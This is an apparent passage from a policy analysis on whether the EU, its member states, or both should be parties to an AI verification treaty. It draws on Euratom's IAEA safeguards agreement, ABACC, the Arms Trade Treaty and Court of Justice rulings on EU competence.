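If a loss exceeds the agreed limit, Euratom must send the IAEA a special report without delay. The IAEA may then ask for a special inspection, but must consult Euratom first. The inspection can extend to places outside the agreed points if Euratom agrees. According to Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, member states strongly resisted these inspections because the power was so broad, and the IAEA has seldom used it.

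Disagreements can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. In an urgent case, the Board can call on Euratom or the state to act at once, even if a formal dispute is under way. Under Article 19, it can take further measures if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred. It does not have to prove that anyone made a weapon or even moved the material. If proof were required, a government could benefit from blocking the inspectors who would look for it.

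The Board must first give Euratom or the state a reasonable chance to reassure it. It can then report the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA's statute also allows the agency to cut off technical assistance, demand the return of materials it has supplied, and suspend a country's membership rights. In practice, the strongest measures would fall on the state, because Euratom has no membership to suspend and only states can be held responsible for a decision to build weapons.

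Other disputes about the agreement can go to five arbitrators. Euratom and the states jointly appoint two, the IAEA appoints two, and those four choose the fifth. A finding under Article 19 is exempt, so a government cannot use arbitration to delay a report to the Security Council. No dispute over any IAEA safeguards agreement has gone to arbitration.

### The Additional Protocol and undeclared material

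The 1973 agreement mainly checks material that operators have declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In response, the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997 to help it look for undeclared activity. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons concluded their version in 1998. It entered into force on 30 April 2004, after all the states involved had ratified it.

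The Additional Protocol divides the reporting duties as follows:

| Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|
| The state | Nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture and trade of specialized equipment, and ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle |
| Euratom | Uranium mines, material not yet pure enough for fuel, and material exempt from safeguards |
| Both | Maps and descriptions of buildings on nuclear sites, and certain radioactive waste |

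Euratom reports on the material its founding treaty covers, and the states report on most of what the treaty doesn't cover, such as equipment and plans. Some governments have asked the Commission to do part of their reporting, but those governments remain legally responsible for it. IAEA inspectors also gained "complementary access", which lets them visit any place on a nuclear site, closed plants and certain other locations, sometimes with less than two hours' notice. They can take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

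In this area, Mildenstein describes Euratom as little more than an "information broker" between its members and the IAEA. The IAEA has also begun to assess each country as a whole instead of plant by plant. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* (2015) records that in January 2010 the IAEA and the Commission agreed to apply a combined system of old and new checks in all non-nuclear-weapon EU states with significant nuclear activities. Euratom has no power to judge a country's whole nuclear programme, so the more closely the IAEA examines states, the more it has to deal with them directly.

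The Euratom model has a serious limit when applied to AI. A regional inspectorate could count chips and check reports at declared data centres, but finding a hidden data centre might depend on electricity data, customs records and intelligence, much of which national authorities hold. The states would then have duties under the inspection agreement as well as the treaty, and would probably take on more over time. Each state might also have to ratify any later protocol that went beyond the inspectorate's powers.

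### Duplicate work and self-inspection

Critics can object that a regional inspectorate wastes money if international inspectors repeat its work, and that Europe is largely inspecting itself if they do not.

The early years of the 1973 agreement support the complaint about waste. At plants handling natural or low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, mainly to watch Euratom's. At more sensitive plants, the two formed joint teams. This was meant to spare operators two sets of visits, but according to Mildenstein it led to systematic duplication and unnecessary cost. In March 1992, a working group recommended abandoning both arrangements.

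On 28 April 1992, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the European energy commissioner, António Cardoso e Cunha, approved a replacement called the New Partnership Approach. Its main rule was "one job, one person", meaning that a single inspector would do each task, with quality controls so both organizations could rely on the result. The two would also share laboratories, train inspectors together, and use cameras and other equipment to replace some visits. Each kept the right to decide which checks it needed to reach its own conclusion.

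This answered the charge of duplication well, but the charge of self-inspection only partly. When a Euratom inspector does the work, the IAEA's independence depends on the quality controls and on its freedom to make further checks. It has that freedom in practice: nuclear sites in Euratom countries received 82 inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021 with either no notice or at most 48 hours' notice. IAEA inspectors carried out some of the unannounced ones alone, without telling even the Commission beforehand. The practice still causes friction. Euratom must take part in the IAEA's short-notice random inspections, so it keeps inspectors on standby, and the two organizations continue to debate the legal rules for such visits.

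A case from 2021 supports both the critics and the defenders. IAEA inspectors using complementary access at a site in an EU country found poorly stored nuclear material that the operator had recorded as used up, discarded or transferred to waste. Euratom's accounts had not revealed the error, as critics of self-inspection would predict. But the Commission was then able to issue a formal warning to the operator, while the IAEA took no enforcement action. Mildenstein argues that this was bad bookkeeping rather than diversion. Published details are limited, so the case is better evidence of how the two inspectorates can complement each other than of how often Euratom misses something.

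With AI, the United States or China would have even more reason to worry about self-inspection, because the EU has an interest in the success of European AI companies. Either country would probably want the right to send international inspectors without warning and to run its own tests. The 1973 agreement shows that a regional inspectorate can accept such checks without giving up its own role.

### France, the United Kingdom and Brexit

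The NPT does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards, but France and the United Kingdom each volunteered some civil sites for inspection and signed a three-way agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. France's agreement is still in force. Euratom can inspect all civil nuclear material in France, while the IAEA inspects only at selected civil facilities and receives reports from the European Commission on the material there. One regional inspectorate can therefore serve countries with very different international obligations, which could be useful if an AI treaty put stricter limits on some countries than on others.

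When Britain left Euratom, it remained a party to the NPT because it had joined the treaty as a state. But it needed a new inspection agreement, because Euratom was a party to the existing one and did much of the inspection work. In 2018 Britain signed an agreement directly with the IAEA, INFCIRC/951, which took effect when the Brexit transition ended on 31 December 2020. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, a national agency that had not run a safeguards system before, took over from Euratom's inspectors.

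Britain's replacement for the Euratom arrangement operates on a modest scale. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards annual report 2025* records 31 IAEA safeguards inspections at four facilities on two sites. This figure can't be compared directly with Euratom's totals because it excludes the Office's own inspections and the IAEA chooses which eligible British facilities to visit.

Brexit supports the case for keeping states in the main treaty. If Euratom alone had promised not to divert civil material, Britain would have needed to make a new promise on leaving. Because Britain had made the promise itself, its basic commitment stayed in force and it had to rebuild only its inspections, with more than two years' warning. A country leaving the EU would face the same task under an AI agreement, and one without a national inspectorate would need to hire and train its own staff before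 the regional inspectors left.

### A party to the agreement but an observer at the IAEA

Euratom has been an observer at the IAEA since 1975, but it cannot become a member because the IAEA's statute admits only states. In March 2006, the European Commission asked EU governments for permission to seek a better status, arguing in its *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission to the Council* (2006) that Euratom regularly had difficulty taking part in IAEA work that fell within its powers. According to a Commission memorandum quoted in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*, Euratom could speak only after all the states had spoken, could not propose texts or amendments, and had no vote, even on subjects where its members had given up the power to act.

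The Commission wanted to be able to vote on behalf of national governments on matters covered by the Euratom Treaty, such as radiation protection. Any change to the IAEA's statute would have needed a two-thirds majority at its General Conference, and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members under their own constitutional procedures. The Commission counted 138 members at the time, so 92 countries would have had to accept the change, many of them with nothing to gain from it.

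Twenty years later, Euratom is still not a member of the IAEA. It addresses the General Conference in its own name, as in the *EURATOM Statement at the General Debate of the 69th Regular Session* (2025), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The EU also makes statements to the Board of Governors. The EEAS's *EU statement agenda item 5c safeguards* supports the Board's proposed action on the IAEA's safeguards report for 2025. Neither organization has a seat on the Board, although the Board approves safeguards agreements and would decide whether Euratom had failed to meet its obligations. However, the 1973 agreement lets Euratom ask the Board to consider a question about the agreement, and requires the Board to invite Euratom to the discussion.

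An AI treaty built on this model would have the same weakness. A European inspectorate would sign the inspection agreement, and any changes to that agreement would need its consent. But it would have no vote when the parties to the main treaty changed the limits on AI training or decided what inspectors should look for. Member states could agree a position in Brussels and vote on its behalf, but this would work only if they all kept to that position. Supporters of the first view accept this weakness because they think decisions about limits are political and belong with governments.

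### Argentina, Brazil and their joint agency

Like Euratom, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) has signed an agreement of this kind. Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment in secret during the 1970s and 1980s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created ABACC to verify compliance. That December, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/435, which entered into force in 1994.

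It is structured much like the 1973 agreement. The two states accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, ABACC undertakes to cooperate with the IAEA, and the IAEA must reach its own conclusions while avoiding unnecessary duplication. However, neither state was a party to the NPT until Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The IAEA then accepted that the existing agreement met the treaty's requirements. States can therefore enter a regional inspection agreement before they join the global treaty that it later serves.

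ABACC is much weaker than Euratom. It cannot legislate for companies or sanction them, and it owns no nuclear material. It draws most of its inspectors from the two national authorities and has each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. If Argentina or Brazil commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end their bilateral agreement and must notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The system relies on each country's interest in catching the other, which would be harder to reproduce among 27 EU members that are not military rivals.

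The timing is the more useful part of the example for Europe. Euratom had been inspecting for more than a decade before it negotiated with the IAEA, while Argentina and Brazil created ABACC and signed the four-party agreement within five months. If EU law proved too weak to support inspections of data centres, member states could set up a joint agency by a separate treaty and give it the necessary rights of entry. They would then need to ratify both that treaty and the global one, and national courts and police would have to enforce access unless the new treaty gave the agency powers closer to Euratom's.

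## Second view: only states should be parties

Weapons treaties bind those who command armies and secret services, and the EU commands neither. Member states lend it soldiers for missions abroad and can call them home, and its intelligence analysts depend largely on what national services choose to send them. Supporters of the second view conclude that the 27 member states should each join an AI verification treaty separately, and that no regional organization should be a party, even to the agreement on inspections. International inspectors would deal with each country about the data centres on its territory, whether a company or an army ran them.

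The argument is strongest for secret military work. Suppose other countries suspected a European defence ministry of training a banned model on its own computers. The EU could not order the ministry to admit inspectors, and might not know the computers existed. The national government could give that order and would have to answer for refusing. If only the EU had joined the treaty, the government could reply that it had promised other countries nothing, and the EU could reply that it had no power over the ministry.

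### National security in the EU treaties

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union exempts a member state from supplying information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A government could rely on this exception to avoid telling the Commission how many AI chips its intelligence service owns. A second exception in the same article lets a member state take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of and trade in arms.

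The EU has a common foreign and security policy, but governments normally make decisions under it unanimously. The few exceptions don't cover decisions with military or defence implications. If an AI treaty fell mainly under this policy, a single government could stop the EU from joining.

The Court of Justice has read the security exceptions narrowly. The arms exception applies only to products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958, which includes military electronic equipment. In a 2012 case about a turntable that the Finnish armed forces wanted for testing electronic warfare equipment, the Court held that a product with similar civilian uses qualifies only if its maker specially designed or substantially modified it for military purposes. An AI chip that a bank could also use would probably fail that test.

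Article 4(2) has limits too. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), France and other governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply to national rules requiring phone and internet companies to keep customers' data for the security services. The Court accepted that the law does not cover what the services do themselves, but held that it does cover duties a government imposes on companies. If the same reasoning applied to AI, the case for the second view would be strong for a defence ministry's own computers, which the AI Act also exempts if their use is purely military, but weaker for commercial data centres, where inspectors would find most of the chips.

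### Euratom and the Greenwich reactor

Even Euratom, which has unusually strong inspection powers, cannot inspect military sites. Article 84 of its treaty exempts nuclear material while it is being specially processed for defence, and afterwards while it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Euratom can therefore inspect uranium for a French submarine at first, but not once that processing begins.

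A dispute over a small reactor in London tested whether the rest of the Euratom Treaty applied to the military. Britain's Ministry of Defence ran the reactor, called Jason, at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich from 1962 to 1996, for training and for research on submarine propulsion. Article 37 requires governments to give the Commission data on their plans for disposing of radioactive waste, so that it can assess the risk to neighbouring countries. Britain refused to supply the data for Jason, and the Commission took Britain to court.

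The Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation was a single task that had to include military sources. Britain, supported by France, replied that the treaty covered only civil uses of nuclear energy, according to *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2005), an entry in InforMEA, a UN-run database of environmental law. The Court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed, sided with the Commission. Nuclear Engineering International reported that he thought governments should disclose such data unless doing so compromised essential security interests.

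The Court rejected that advice on 12 April 2005 and dismissed the Commission's case. It noted that the Euratom Treaty's preamble refers to peaceful uses. Its main reason, according to InforMEA's longer summary, was that the treaty contains no exceptions to protect national defence. The same states had included such exceptions in the treaty establishing the European Economic Community, which they signed on the same day. The Court inferred that the Euratom Treaty did not need them because it did not cover military activities.

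That reasoning settles the matter for Euratom but is awkward for the second view when applied to the EU. The current EU treaties contain the kind of exception that the Court did not find in Euratom's. If an exception implies that the rules would otherwise apply, EU law can cover defence matters until a government validly invokes Article 346. The Court also left the Commission another possible way to get the Jason data. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Commission might use a different treaty power, with the Council's support.

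The Greenwich case also shows a practical advantage of having only states as parties. Jason was clearly a naval reactor, but a commercial data centre may rent the same computers to a bank one week and a defence ministry the next, so a regional inspectorate would need a rule for when its authority ended. A state responsible for both civilian and military work could not escape its treaty duties by moving a project from one to the other, unless the treaty exempted military uses.

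### Who can join the main arms control treaties

The final clauses of the treaties that come closest to an AI verification treaty admit only states:

| Treaty | Clauses on joining | Who checks compliance | Who sits on the governing council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Article IX | The IAEA, under separate agreements | 35 states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Articles XVIII and XX | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 41 states |
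| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Articles XI and XIII | A separate organization with a worldwide network of sensors, and inspectors once the treaty is in force | 51 states, once the treaty is in force |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for the second view because its inspectors enter private factories. Some substances that chemical companies make for plastics or medicines can also be used in weapons, much as AI models have both harmless and dangerous uses. Each party must pass its own laws to carry out the convention and name a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). All 27 EU countries have done this. The EU regulates the chemical industry and the export of chemicals with military uses, but the convention has worked since 1997 without the EU as a party.

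Speed is another reason to prefer states. Any party to the convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, and that country may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. No government has ever made such a demand, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work. But a national government could at least give the necessary orders in that time, whereas the EU would have to go through a national government to get inspectors into a barracks.

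The withdrawal rules in these treaties are also written for states. A party may withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty if extraordinary events have put at risk "the supreme interests of its country". The other two treaties use almost the same words. An organization has no country, and its members might disagree about whether their supreme interests were at risk.

These clauses are weaker evidence than they may seem that negotiators consider organizations unsuitable. The European Communities had no common foreign policy in 1968, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature ten months before the EU existed. The Arms Trade Treaty is stronger evidence, because when it was negotiated the EU existed, had the legal capacity to make treaties, and asked to join.

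### The EU's attempt to join the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty sets common rules for international sales of tanks, warships, missiles, small arms and other conventional weapons. A government must refuse an export if it knows the buyer would use the arms for genocide or certain war crimes. In other cases, it must assess the risk of serious abuses before approving the sale. The treaty has no inspectors, and each party runs its own export controls and reports on them.

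The EU had supported the idea of an arms trade treaty since 2005. *The European Union and the Arms Trade Treaty* (Romanyshyn 2013), a study based partly on interviews with officials, reports that EU members had shared criteria for arms exports since 1998 and that the EU spent more than €2.3 million on 13 regional seminars to promote the treaty. Part of the treaty covered trade, an area where only the EU can legislate for its members, so in May 2012 the Commission asked for a clause allowing regional organizations to become parties.

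The EU asked for the clause late. Romanyshyn found no mention of it in EU statements until the negotiating conference opened in New York that July, after four preparatory meetings. The member states were not fully united either. Britain, which had launched the treaty initiative with six other countries, did not endorse the clause. In June, member governments failed to agree on a binding decision about the parts of the treaty that fell under foreign and security policy, and settled for non-binding conclusions. Depauw (2012), in *The European Union's Involvement in Negotiating an Arms Trade Treaty*, reports that smaller countries regretted this because they have more influence at the UN when the EU acts together, while larger ones had more to lose from a common line.

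The EU could speak at the conference and propose amendments that its members had agreed, but it could not vote. One of its diplomats told Romanyshyn that other countries knew this, so "it doesn't cost anything to listen to you". The conference worked by consensus, which gave every state a veto.

China used that veto against the clause. Its stated reason was the EU's embargo on arms sales to China, imposed after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and not the EU's legal powers. On the last day of the conference, China's delegate said he had "no room for flexibility" unless the EU lifted the embargo by the end of the day. The political scientist Matthew Bolton, who was in the room, recorded this in Global Policy's *Finding Beauty in the Ugly End to the Arms Trade Treaty Conference*. Global Issues' *U.S., Russia and China Stick to Their Guns* (2012) adds that the request made people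 laugh.

The Heritage Foundation (2013), an American think tank that opposed the treaty, quotes the delegate more fully. In its version, the delegate said that "bilateral relations will affect multilateral relations", and asked why China should cooperate with the EU if the EU did not treat it as an equal. Heritage wanted to show that the conference was not serious, which is a reason to treat its account with caution. But the link to the embargo is well established, because Bolton, who sympathized with the treaty's campaigners, reported the same ultimatum, and an EU official gave Romanyshyn the same explanation.

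The accounts differ on whether China objected to regional organizations in general. The East African Community and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) also wanted to join, and in Bolton's account China rejected them along with the EU. The Daily Signal, a news site founded by the Heritage Foundation, describes a speech in which China said it would gladly let other regional groups sign but not the EU. Both accounts may be right. A clause open to regional organizations would have let the EU in, so China had to block the whole clause to keep the EU out.

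The July conference failed for other reasons. The United States asked for more time, and Russia, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela took the same position. When talks resumed in March 2013, the Commission had a mandate to negotiate on matters within the EU's exclusive competence. Seven member states named the clause among their priorities at the opening session, but the final text still left it out.

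Iran, North Korea and Syria then blocked consensus on that text, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority on 2 April 2013. The Arms Control Association's *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote* records that China, India and Russia abstained. The negotiators had left out the clause that China opposed, but *Substantive Justice or Procedural Justice* (Zhang 2014) attributes China's abstention to its objection to adopting an arms control treaty by vote, which might set a precedent for decisions on matters such as American arms sales to Taiwan.

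The final text of the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) allows only states to sign or join (Article 21). The preamble mentions regional organizations only as bodies that can help states carry out the treaty when asked. The Commission pointed out that the parties could admit the EU later by amending the treaty with a three-quarters majority, but Article 20 sets further conditions that make this harder. The parties can consider amendments only every three years, and only if a majority first agrees to discuss the proposal. After the vote, a majority of all parties must formally accept the amendment, and it then applies only to those that have accepted it. China joined the treaty in 2020, so it could now vote against an amendment admitting the EU and refuse to accept the amendment if it passed.

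The episode gives the second view practical support. When negotiators need consensus, a dispute with one powerful country can be enough to keep the EU out, and insisting on including it puts the rest of the treaty at risk. But the episode gives little support to the claim that organizations do not belong in arms control, because China was bargaining over an embargo and two African organizations had also asked for the right to join.

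### Member states acting for the EU

The Arms Trade Treaty excluded the EU, which created a legal problem. Member states could join, but only the EU had the power to make promises about trade and other matters within its exclusive competence.

The Court of Justice had dealt with a similar problem in Opinion 2/91 (1993), which concerned an International Labour Organization (ILO) convention on the safe use of chemicals at work. The ILO admits only states. Its rules prevented the Community from joining the convention but did not take away the Community's powers over part of it. The Court held that the Community could exercise those powers through its member states, acting jointly in its interest.

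Article 2(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now provides the legal basis for such an authorization. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States to ratify* (2013) identified the parts of the Arms Trade Treaty that needed it. Import and export controls came under trade policy, and other provisions affected EU rules on civilian firearms and on moving defence products between member states.

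The Commission also had to check that the treaty would not force governments to break EU law. The risk arose because companies can move many military goods within the EU under general licences that cover repeated shipments. Depauw notes that member states had to be careful about demanding that the treaty require a separate licence for each shipment, since they did not use such licences among themselves. The Commission concluded that the final text was compatible with EU law.

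The Council of the European Union authorized member states to sign the Arms Trade Treaty in May 2013, a week before it opened for signature. Parliament consented to ratification on 5 February 2014, and the Council then adopted its *Council Decision of 3 March 2014 authorising Member States to ratify* (2014). The decision authorizes them to ratify "in the interests of the Union", but only for matters within the Union's exclusive competence, and they needed no permission for anything else. According to the Council's press release, *Council authorises member states to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty* (2014), governments had to wait for this decision before ratifying.

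Seventeen EU member states ratified the Arms Trade Treaty together on 2 April 2014, providing about a third of the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force. The Council had authorised member states to join but had not required it, and Greece and Cyprus ratified only in 2016. All member states are now parties, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Control of arms export*. If one country took two years longer than its neighbours to join an AI treaty, companies could keep their chips there in the meantime without admitting international inspectors.

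Once they have joined, member states are still bound by EU law in how they act. In 2005 Greece proposed that the International Maritime Organization, another body that admits only states, look into checklists for monitoring the security of ships and ports. The EU already had its own rules on the subject. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that Greece had broken EU law by making the proposal alone, even though the EU could not have made it as a member. In 2014 the Court confirmed that the Council can set a common position for member states to take in an international body that the EU has not joined.

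The EU could therefore still influence AI verification under a treaty open only to states. If part of the subject fell within the EU's exclusive competence, member states would need its permission to join, and might later need an agreed EU position before proposing a new inspection method. Supporters of the second view can accept this, since other countries would still deal only with governments. But the EU would have made no commitment to those countries. If a later EU law limited what companies could show to foreign inspectors, the member states would have to break either that law or the treaty.

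### Firearms, reactors and aid

Critics of the second view can point to several cases in which the EU or Euratom took part in agreements about weapons. The most important is Euratom's 1973 safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but the states themselves made the promise not to build nuclear weapons. Most of the other agreements were not really arms control.

The UN Firearms Protocol of 2001 looks like the closest match to the Arms Trade Treaty because it covers some of the same weapons. It requires parties to criminalize unlicensed manufacture and trafficking, to mark guns so that police can trace them, and to license exports. Article 17 lets a regional organization join if at least one of its members has signed. The EU became a party in 2014. The Council's decision to join appeared in the same issue of the EU's *Official Journal* as its decision authorizing member states to ratify the Arms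 Trade Treaty.

The protocol belongs to a UN convention against organized crime. It does not apply to sales between states, or to other transfers by states where applying it would interfere with their right to act in the interest of national security. Governments were agreeing to control smugglers and gun dealers, so they had less reason to care whether a regional organization joined. China signed the protocol in 2002 despite its clause on regional organizations, then rejected such a clause in the Arms Trade Treaty ten years later. An AI treaty aimed only at criminals who steal or misuse models might admit the EU just as easily, but one that limited what governments could build would be closer to the Arms Trade Treaty.

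Euratom's membership of the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) had more to do with nuclear weapons. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The United States, South Korea and Japan founded KEDO the next year to supply the oil and reactors. Euratom joined in 1997, agreed to contribute 75 million ecus (the unit that preceded the euro) over five years, and received a seat on the executive board. But KEDO was an energy project that supported an arms control deal. The IAEA monitored the freeze, and Euratom accepted no limits on weapons. KEDO ended the reactor project in 2006 with neither reactor finished.

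In 2004 the Council used its foreign and security policy powers to fund ECOWAS's work on a West African moratorium on small arms. The Commission challenged the decision in Case C-91/05, arguing that the money should have come under development policy, where the Commission had a larger role. In 2008 the Court of Justice agreed and annulled the decision. It found that controlling small arms could serve both security and development, and the treaties then in force gave priority to the Community's development powers. The Lisbon Treaty removed that priority in 2009, so the Court might decide a similar case differently today. The judgment shows that a measure about weapons need not belong to security policy, but the case concerned only EU funding for other countries' controls.

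Article 37 of the Treaty on European Union is a more serious difficulty for the second view. It allows the EU to make agreements with countries and organizations on foreign and security policy. The EU has used it for agreements on protecting classified information, including one with NATO in 2003 and one with the United States in 2007, and for agreements on the terms on which foreign troops join its missions. These are security agreements, and the EU made them without its member states as parties, so EU law does not bar the EU from every security treaty.

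However, these agreements mostly concern the EU's own documents, staff and missions, while an AI treaty would require access to other people's buildings. With unanimous support from its members, the EU could promise inspections under Article 37 of the Treaty on European Union, but Article 24 rules out legislation under the foreign and security policy. To require a company to open its data centre, the EU would need another power, such as its power over the internal market, or national laws in all 27 countries.

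## Third view: the EU and its member states should join together

EU law could oblige a company to admit international inspectors to its data centre, but only the national government could admit them to any part the army used. Supporters of the third view therefore want the EU and its member states to join an AI verification treaty together. Each duty in the treaty would then bind whichever of them had the power to carry it out.

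Joint membership would give the EU a vote, which a regional inspectorate would not have under the first view. It would also give the EU direct obligations to other countries, which the second view would not. Member governments would keep their seats at the meetings, and the EU would have to keep its own laws in line with the treaty. Other countries already know this arrangement, since the EU and its member states both belong to the UN conventions on organized crime and corruption. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) notes this in recommending that the EU join a similar convention on cybercrime.

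### When EU law requires a mixed agreement

EU law requires some mixed agreements, which the EU and its member states join together, and governments choose others. Niedźwiedź (2019), in *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)*, explains that a mixed agreement is compulsory if one part of a treaty falls within the EU's powers, another falls within powers that only the member states hold, and neither part is merely incidental. Neither the EU nor its members could then accept the whole treaty alone. If they share power over everything in the treaty, the EU may join without them, and joint membership is a political choice. Governments usually press for joint membership anyway, because they don't want their shared powers to be overlooked.

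An AI treaty that opened the computers of intelligence services to inspectors would probably have to be mixed, because national security is the sole responsibility of the member states. A treaty limited to commercial data centres might not have to be mixed.

Who pays for a treaty can also determine who joins it. The European Court of Justice's *Draft International Agreement on Natural Rubber Case (Opinion 1/78)* (1979), a different case from Ruling 1/78 on nuclear theft, concerned a plan to steady the price of rubber. An international organization, funded by the parties, would buy rubber when prices fell and sell from its stock when they rose. The Commission argued that this was trade policy, so only the European Community could take part. The Council replied that rubber was a strategic product relevant to defence, and that the member states would have to pay the Community's share of the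 costs.

The Court sided with the Commission on the agreement's subject matter. It held that a product's strategic importance did not take it out of trade policy, which would help the EU if governments argued that AI chips were too strategically important to fall under trade policy. But who could join also depended on the financing, which the negotiators had not yet settled. The Court held that only the Community could join if its budget paid for the stock, but that the member states should join too if they paid directly.

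Governments that paid for AI inspectors could cite this opinion to claim seats of their own, but they might not succeed. In 1994 the Court held that paying part of the World Trade Organization's expenses did not by itself entitle member states to join its founding agreement, because that money covered only running costs. The rubber stock, by contrast, was the main instrument of the rubber agreement. Inspectors' salaries look more like running costs, though an international fund that bought up chips would be closer to the rubber stock.

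### The Singapore agreement and the rail convention

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion 2/15* (2017) dealt with a much broader treaty, a trade agreement with Singapore. The Commission and the Parliament thought the EU could conclude it alone. The Council and every government that submitted observations disagreed. The Court found that the EU had exclusive competence over almost all of it, including trade in services, intellectual property, competition and the provisions on labour and the environment.

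The only exceptions were portfolio investment, in which investors buy shares without seeking influence over the company, and a system for settling disputes between investors and governments. Because that system took disputes away from national courts, the EU could not set it up without the member states' consent. A clause in an AI treaty that sent companies' complaints about inspectors to an international tribunal could face the same objection.

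The Singapore agreement also contained rules on verification, notification and the exchange of information. The Court decided who had competence over these rules by looking at the subject they concerned. The EU shared competence with the member states over rules concerning portfolio investment, as it did over portfolio investment itself, and had exclusive competence over the rest. By the same reasoning, competence to accept checks on AI training would depend on who has competence over AI training.

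The EU responded by splitting the agreement in two. The trade part took effect in November 2019 without the member states as parties, while the part on investment protection went to national parliaments. AI treaty negotiators could likewise put the provisions that require the member states to be parties into a separate protocol.

Shared competence does not always lead to joint membership, as the Court clarified in Case C-600/14, a dispute about rail transport. Some lawyers had concluded otherwise from Opinion 2/15, issued less than seven months earlier. Segura Serrano (2017) wrote that the Court had "chosen to impose" a mixed agreement in that opinion.

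The EU joined the Convention concerning International Carriage by Rail in 2011. All its member states except Cyprus and Malta were also parties. In June 2014 the Council adopted an EU position on several proposed amendments, some of which concerned private contracts for carrying goods. Germany voted against the position and then challenged it in court, arguing that the EU had no common rules on such contracts and therefore no power to take a position on them abroad.

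The Court rejected this in December 2017. It held that whether the EU has the power to act internationally is a separate question from whether that power is exclusive. The EU may act under a shared power even where it has never legislated, if an international commitment is necessary to achieve an aim of its founding treaties. The Court also explained that its earlier opinion on Singapore had only acknowledged that the Council would not find the majority needed for the EU to act alone on portfolio investment. Niedźwiedź concludes that a shared power does not always require the EU and its member states to join an agreement together.

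The Council therefore has the choice where competence is shared, and governments with enough votes to block a qualified majority can insist on joint membership. They may have good reason to, because the judgment did not settle whether member states lose a shared power once the EU has used it in an international body. Niedźwiedź doubts that adopting a voting position has that effect, but a government that worries about it may feel safer with its own seat.

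### When only some member states join

Member states often join a mixed agreement at different times, and some never do. Treaties handle this differently. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, lets a regional organization join even if none of its members do, but the organization must then carry out every obligation. If any of its members are also parties, they and the organization decide how to divide responsibility for the obligations. The EU can join the UN Convention against Cybercrime only if at least one member state does.

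Under the Stockholm Convention, the EU can cast as many votes as it has members that are parties, but only if none of those members votes separately. The EU therefore loses a vote for each member government that stays out. If an AI treaty required a three-quarters majority to change its rules, the EU with all 27 votes could block a change on its own only if fewer than 108 parties voted.

Joint membership covers every duty in a treaty only for member states that have joined it themselves. Suppose Austria stayed out of an AI treaty that the EU and the other 26 member states had joined. EU law binds all member states to agreements the EU concludes, so Austria would still have to help carry out the EU's part, such as providing access to commercial data centres. But it would have made no promise about its army's computers, and other countries would have no right under the treaty to inspect them.

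### Sweden's proposal and the duty of cooperation

When member states join a treaty alongside the EU, EU law limits what they can do at treaty meetings. They must cooperate with the EU institutions so that the two present a united position abroad. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the extent of this duty in *Commission v Sweden* (2010).

Sweden wanted the Stockholm Convention to ban PFOS, a chemical used in firefighting foam and stain-resistant coatings. In March 2005 the Council recommended that the Community and its members consider proposing up to three more substances for the convention, looking first at those already controlled under a European air pollution agreement, which did not cover PFOS. On 6 July a Council working party agreed that the EU should propose some substances at the convention's next conference, but postponed deciding which ones. Eight days later,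 Sweden proposed PFOS on its own.

The Commission took Sweden to court, though it accepted that the power to propose PFOS was shared. Sweden argued that sharing the power left it free to act, because the Council had taken no formal decision. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom supported Sweden. They also compared the proposal to a stricter national environmental law, which EU law permitted.

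The Court ruled against Sweden. It held that the duty of cooperation applies to shared powers as well as exclusive ones, and that a common position needs no particular form if there is enough evidence of its content. The Council's conclusions and the working party's minutes showed a strategy of not proposing PFOS for the time being, partly for economic reasons. The convention required richer parties to help poorer ones pay to comply, so each new substance could increase the richer parties' costs.

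The comparison with national law failed because a Swedish law would bind only Sweden, whereas a new entry in the convention could bind the whole EU unless it opted out within a year. The voting rules added to the problem because Sweden and the EU could not both vote on the proposal, so a Swedish vote for it would deprive the EU of its bloc of votes. By the time Sweden lost the case, the parties to the convention had already decided to restrict PFOS, which was part of what Sweden wanted.

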